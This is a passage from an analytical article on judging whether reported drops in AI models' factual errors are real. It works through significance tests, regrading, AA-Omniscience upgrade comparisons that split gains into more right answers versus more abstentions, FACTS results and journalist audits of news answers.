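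Repeating each prompt reduces uncertainty if a model's answers vary. Suppose half the prompts never lead to an error and the other half do so 20% of the time. Collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one would reduce the standard error of the average error rate by more than half. But if a model always fails on the same tenth of the prompts, repeating them doesn't reduce the uncertainty. OpenAI warns that the confidence intervals in its tests of dangerous capabilities can be too narrow, because it calculates them by resampling the attempts at each problem, which doesn't fully account for differences between problems.

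The more comparisons a report makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The August 2026 card covers two new models, three prompt sets and two error rates, for a total of 12 comparisons. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which requires a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.4%, for each comparison. Chance is unlikely to explain that card's results, because OpenAI reported large improvements for both models on all three prompt sets.

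### Is a three-point change real?

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August 15 version on SimpleQA.

| | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46% | 44% |
| Wrong (error share) | 49% | 52% |
| Not answered | 5% | 4% |

Wei and colleagues expected SimpleQA scores to vary little from run to run because the test has 4,326 questions. If OpenAI used all of them, the difference between two independent error shares near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A 3-point rise is 2.8 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 200 comparisons. But the published figures are rounded, so the rise could be as small as 2 points, and a difference of at least 2 points would occur by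 chance about 6% of the time.

Both versions faced the same questions, so a paired test would probably show whether the increase is real. If exactly one version was wrong on 20% of the questions, or about 865, a rise of 2 points would be nearly three standard errors and a rise of 3 points more than four. The increase is therefore probably real, but the 20% is an assumption, and OpenAI would need to publish the paired counts to confirm it.

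Statistical significance doesn't show whether the update made the model less accurate or some setting changed between the two runs. The GPT-5 launch card, published a week before the August 15 version, reported an error share of 47% for gpt-5-main, so even figures from the same month differ by 2 points. The card also reported that GPT-4o got 44% right and 52% wrong, the same as the updated model's October results. If the two documents are comparable, ChatGPT's default model had lost its whole advantage over GPT-4o on this test within two months.

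### Regrading stored answers

The basic remedy for changes in grading is to save every model's answers and regrade them all with the same grader. The evaluator should store each answer with its prompt, model version, settings, date and any web pages the model retrieved. The grader should see the answers in random order, in a uniform format and without the models' names, to reduce favouritism, though style may still identify some models. For facts that change, the grader should judge each answer by what was true on the day the model wrote it.

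People should then check samples of both the flagged and the passed claims, separately for each model. In the earlier example, the grader flagged 278 of the old model's 10,000 claims. Checking all 278 would reveal 80 real errors. Checking 1,000 of the 9,722 passed claims might reveal 2 more, which suggests about 19 among all the passed claims. The estimated total of 99 is close to the true 100, after 1,278 checks instead of 10,000. This method doesn't need an estimate of the grader's specificity, but it is still imprecise. If the sample had contained 5 missed errors, the estimate would have been 129.

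Regrading stored answers can show how much a new grader changes the results, but correcting for different prompts or settings requires rerunning the models. If OpenAI had run its December grader on gpt-5-thinking's stored August answers, it could have measured how much of the fall from 4.5% to 1.1% came from grading. A fixed set of answers with human-checked labels would serve the same purpose for every later grader, as anchor items do for a new version of a test.

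## What the published record shows when the adjustments are applied

On a short-answer test, any fall in wrong answers equals the rise in right answers plus the rise in unanswered ones. Readers can calculate the share of each from a model's accuracy and the fraction of its non-correct responses that are wrong answers. AA-Omniscience suits this calculation because Artificial Analysis used the same 6,000 questions, without web search, from November 2025 until it replaced the set in October 2026. Here, "unanswered" includes partially correct answers, because the published rates combine them with abstentions.

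### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent improvement came in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher. The announcement gives neither model's accuracy, but other published scores narrow both down to within about a point. If *h* is the hallucination rate,

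accuracy = (net score + *h*) ÷ (1 + *h*)

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) described Sol's net score as a minor improvement on GPT-5.5's, which was 20. Sol's accuracy was therefore at least (0.20 + 0.92) ÷ 1.92, or 58%. In the September ranking by Jackson and colleagues, the third-place net score was 43, and Astra at maximum effort was not in the top three. Astra's accuracy was therefore at most (0.43 + 0.51) ÷ 1.51, or 62%. These limits differ by 4 points, which matches the reported gain, so the true figures must be close to 58% and 62%.

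Per 100 questions, Sol gave about 38 wrong answers and Astra about 19. Astra gave 4 more right answers and left 15 more questions unanswered, so about a fifth of the drop in errors came from more right answers and the rest from answering less. The share from right answers hardly depends on the estimates above, staying between 18% and 24% for any Sol accuracy from 50% to 65%.

However, Astra's lower number of wrong answers was not due only to answering fewer questions. If Sol had skipped questions at random until it answered as few as Astra, it would have had about 49 right answers and 32 wrong ones, compared with Astra's 62 and 19. Astra must have been able to answer more of the questions correctly, been better at declining those it would have got wrong, or both. Only a test that requires both models to answer every question could separate these explanations.

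The comparison used the same questions and the same named effort level, but the models may differ in size. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that larger models tend to be more accurate on this test, at least among models with published weights. Some of the 4-point gain may therefore come from greater model size.

### Thirteen upgrades on the same questions

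The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of models. Most of the figures come from the detailed results that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, and the rest come from later announcements and rankings. The models ran with reasoning on, generally at the highest effort level available. The OpenAI rows skip GPT-5.4. The last column gives the penalties for a wrong answer at which the newer model scores higher. A penalty of 1 cancels out one right answer.

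| Upgrade | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered (%) | Net score | Newer model wins when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 | 38 → 41 | 54 → 49 | 8 → 11 | −15 → −8 | any value |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 41 → 38 | 49 → 32 | 11 → 30 | −8 → 6 | above 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 38 → 44 | 32 → 45 | 30 → 11 | 6 → −1 | below 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 44 → 57 | 45 → 37 | 11 → 6 | −1 → 20 | any value |
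| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 → 58 | 37 → 38 | 6 → 3 | 20 → 20 | 1 or less, and perhaps slightly more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 58 → 62 | 38 → 19 | 3 → 18 | 20 → 43 | any value |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 39 → 56 | 53 → 40 | 8 → 4 | −14 → 16 | any value |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 55 | 40 → 22 | 4 → 22 | 16 → 33 | above 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 22 → 32 | 22 → 32 | 56 → 36 | 0 → 0 | below about 1 |
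| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | 32 → 40 | 32 → 28 | 36 → 32 | 0 → 12 | any value |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 46 → 46 | 32 → 33 | 22 → 21 | 13 → 14 | below about 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | 46 → 46 | 33 → 20 | 21 → 35 | 14 → 26 | above about 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | 65 → 67 | 22 → 24 | 13 → 9 | 43 → 43 | below about 1 |

In five of the thirteen upgrades, the newer model scores higher than its predecessor at every penalty for wrong answers, because it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In three others (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7), it gave far fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones. Those three score higher than their predecessors unless the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. In the remaining five, the newer model gave more wrong answers than its predecessor, though the increase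 was sometimes tiny.

Both of Google's upgrades raised the net score, the first by 30 points and the second by 17, but in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro gave 1,014 more right answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 792 fewer wrong ones. It also left 222 fewer questions unanswered, so the fall in errors came entirely from more right answers. Its hallucination rate still rose from 87% to 91%, because the questions it newly answered correctly dropped out of the denominator.

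Gemini 3.1 Pro then gave 1,067 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but also 39 fewer right ones, and left 1,106 more questions unanswered. The drop in wrong answers came entirely from answering fewer questions, and this time the hallucination rate fell, from 91% to 50%. The first upgrade brought all of the gain in right answers, while the second made the model more cautious, avoiding about 27 errors for each right answer lost. A reader who looked only at the hallucination rate would wrongly conclude that Google had made no progress with Gemini 3 Pro and a great deal with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

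OpenAI's smaller models show the same pattern as Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 mini gave 1,155 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and 41 fewer right ones. This closely matches the two models' results on SimpleQA, so those results were not specific to SimpleQA's questions.

### The choice of baseline

Accuracy rose with each new OpenAI model except GPT-5.1, while the share of unanswered questions went from 11% to 30%, 11%, 3% and then 18%. The share of Astra's improvement that seems to come from knowledge therefore depends on which earlier model it is compared with.

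| Baseline for GPT-6 Astra | Fall in wrong answers (points) | From more right answers | From more unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 | 25 | −12 |

Astra improved on its immediate predecessor mainly by answering fewer questions, but its improvement over GPT-5, released about a year earlier, came mainly from getting more questions right. It answers more questions than GPT-5.1 did and gives fewer wrong answers, so answering less can't explain any of its improvement over GPT-5.1.

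For Google, the share of questions answered wrongly fell 31 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 16 points from more right answers and 15 from more unanswered questions. Both companies' models gave many more right answers over these longer periods. This is good evidence of wider factual recall, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left too few questions unanswered to account for the gains. Even if GPT-5 had correctly guessed every question it left unanswered, it would have got only 51% right, compared with Astra's 62%.

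The longer comparisons hold fewer things fixed. OpenAI added higher effort levels over the year, and Artificial Analysis changed its grading model in August 2026.

### Reversals and flat results

The clearest reversal is in the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. With each model at its highest available effort level, GPT-5.2 gave 6 more right answers and 13 more wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.1. The March figures from Jackson and colleagues show a completely different result when both models run without reasoning.

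| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 37.6% | 32.0% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 29.1% | 64.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29.3% | 43.0% | 27.7% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave 21 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.1, and almost the same number of right ones. The upgrade therefore made reliability worse for people who used the highest setting and much better for those who used the fastest. GPT-5.2's new extra-high setting doesn't fully explain the decline, because even at medium effort GPT-5.2 gave about 6 more wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.1 did at high effort, and no more right ones.

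More reasoning affects different companies' models differently. Going from medium to extra-high effort made GPT-5.2 answer more often, which added 7 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered less often with reasoning on and gave 9 fewer wrong answers. Changing the effort level along with the model can therefore produce a gain or loss as large as those between generations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 10 more right answers and 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had left more than half of the questions unanswered, so the increase in errors came with a large increase in how often the model answered. Sonnet 4.6 then gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Sonnet 4.5 while answering slightly more often. Because it didn't reduce errors by answering fewer questions overall, this is one of the clearest gains in the table, though its effort setting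 may not match Sonnet 4.5's.

Opus 5 followed a similar pattern to Sonnet 4.5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was 7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. That rate applies to fewer questions, because Opus 5 got more right, but the number of wrong answers still rose. Opus 5 was less accurate than Fable 5, which got 65% right. At 65% accuracy, Opus 5 would have answered 17.5% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 15% for Opus 4.8, and the gap is wider at lower accuracies. The upgrade therefore added at least 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it still raised the net score because it added more right answers than wrong ones.

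Opus 4.6 performed about the same as Opus 4.5. It gave 40 more right answers and 26 more wrong ones out of 6,000. Its error share was 0.4 points higher, which is less than the 0.9-point standard error the difference would have if the two models' errors were independent.

Fable 5.1 also had the same net score as its predecessor, with about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis reported that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions, but right and wrong answers account for only 91.0%. This suggests that it gave partially correct answers to about 2.4% of the questions and abstained on 6.6%.

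Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 at its launch in June 2026. By September, the model's published accuracy and hallucination rate implied a score of 43 on the same questions. The change of grading model may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does. Changes of 2 or 3 points between results from different months are therefore weak evidence of progress.

Fable 5 and its successors also don't answer every question themselves, because Anthropic's system can send a request to another model when its safety checks flag it. With Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis' whole set of benchmarks, mostly in scientific questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. With Fable 5.1, either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answered the redirected requests, and Artificial Analysis reported that these replacements produced about 4% of the output. The scores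 therefore measure the mixture of models that a user of the product would receive, and a better replacement model could raise them without any change to Fable.

### The newest Claude and Gemini models

The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models are from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, so they can't be compared directly with the results above. The change of version probably hides part of Fable 5.2's improvement.

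| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, original version | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

According to Artificial Analysis, most models score lower on version 1.1. If Fable 5.1 does too, the true gain in net score is more than 24 points. Fable 5.1 could instead score higher on version 1.1 if the corrections to faulty questions raised its score by more than the removal of the easiest questions lowered it. The unanswered share is about the same in both rows, which suggests that Fable 5.2 halved its wrong answers by getting more questions right. Calculating exactly how much of the reduction came from correct answers would require both models' counts on the new questions.

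Gemini 4 Carbon almost certainly gives far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly on version 1.1, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the easier original version. But it got no more than about 66% right, so it must have left at least 30% unanswered, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Greater caution probably explains much of the drop in wrong answers, though the harder questions would also have made Gemini 3.1 Pro leave more unanswered. The same limits apply to Gemini 4 Argon.

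### Where OpenAI's tests and outside tests disagree

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.1, but on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark, GPT-5.2 gave 40% more wrong answers. Neither web search nor reasoning effort is the main reason for the disagreement, because OpenAI also reported fewer errors with search turned off, and both companies compared the models at their highest effort settings.

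The results most likely differ because the prompts differ. OpenAI used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A model knows enough to answer most of these, and it can leave out details it is unsure of. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.1 got only 38% of the questions right, so the score depends heavily on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5.2 answered 19 more questions per 100 than GPT-5.1 but got only 6 more right. This extra guessing would add many errors on AA-Omniscience but few in an ordinary conversation. Both results can therefore be correct, and OpenAI's is closer to what most ChatGPT users encounter.

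The results for GPT-5.6 Sol seem to conflict even more, but the tests compared different pairs of models. Artificial Analysis tested the July release at maximum effort and found about as many wrong answers as with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. In August, OpenAI reported about 60% fewer factual errors for that month's version for ordinary chat than for GPT-5.5 Instant. We can infer little about the July model from the August result.

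The tests consistently show improvement for Astra. OpenAI found that it made fewer errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged, and Astra's frequent abstentions on the Arctic questions are consistent with its lower answer rate on AA-Omniscience. These results make it unlikely that either company's choice of questions produced the whole improvement, but they don't show that the gain is equally large in everyday use.

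### Answers based on documents

Recalling facts and staying faithful to a document are different abilities, and an upgrade can improve one while weakening the other. The four parts of Google's FACTS suite test stored knowledge, questions that need web search, questions about images, and long answers that must rely on a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the same prompts.

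| Share of acceptable answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Web search | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Images | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Supplied documents | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| Average | 62.1% | 68.8% |

The 13-point gain on stored knowledge is consistent with the 17-point rise in accuracy on AA-Omniscience. This agreement matters because Google both designed FACTS and built the models, while Artificial Analysis is an outside company. Although its average was higher, the newer model did slightly worse on images and 5 points worse on supplied documents, the task closest to summarizing a report or a contract.

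FACTS held the prompts and the grading method fixed, but not the length of the answers. It also counted unanswered questions as failures, so its scores can't show how much of a change came from caution. On the document test, an answer can fail because the document doesn't support a claim or because the answer doesn't address the request, so the decline doesn't prove that Gemini 3 Pro made more unsupported statements.

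The document results for Sol and Astra are less informative. On GDP.pdf, a test based on long professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts and Sol on 27%. The test has only 100 tasks, each attempted five times, and attempts at the same task are not independent, so the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Answers can also fail for missing details as well as false ones, so even a clear gain would not show that Astra fabricates less.

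The newer version of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, comes closer to measuring fabrication in long work. Models read case files and write documents such as legal memos. The original version graded each document against a list of criteria. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 also compares the document with the source files and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Because one score combines completeness and accuracy, a higher score could still come from fewer omissions rather than fewer hallucinations. Publishing the pass rate with and without the hallucination check would show how much otherwise acceptable work contains a material hallucination.

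### Repeated audits of news answers

Audits by journalists are closer to what the public encounters than tests of obscure facts are, but much less is held constant in them. BBC journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of the answers (*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, BBC, February 2025). In a larger study of the same four assistants, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found significant problems in 45% of the answers (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025).

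The second study added countries, languages and graders, and the news had changed, so the fall from 51% to 45% doesn't measure progress. Comparing only the BBC's results is fairer and shows some improvement. But the assistants' models, search systems and standing instructions could all have changed between the two rounds, so the improvement can't be credited to new models alone.

"Significant problems" also covers much more than fabrication. In the October study, 31% of answers had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information. An assistant could improve its overall result by citing sources properly while making just as many false statements. The accuracy figure is a better measure of fabrication, though it also counts as errors facts that were true when the source was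 written.

Gemini did worst in that study, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. This is consistent with its strong results on tests of recall, because the study examined the consumer product, including how it found and cited news articles, while AA-Omniscience tests a specified model without search or citations.

The NewsGuard audits show improvement or decline depending on the months compared, so they don't establish whether news answers became more reliable in 2025. A better audit would put the same questions to the old and new models in the same week, with access to the same articles, and have journalists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should also repeat the test with each product's own search system, because a more accurate model can still give readers false news if it retrieves worse sources.
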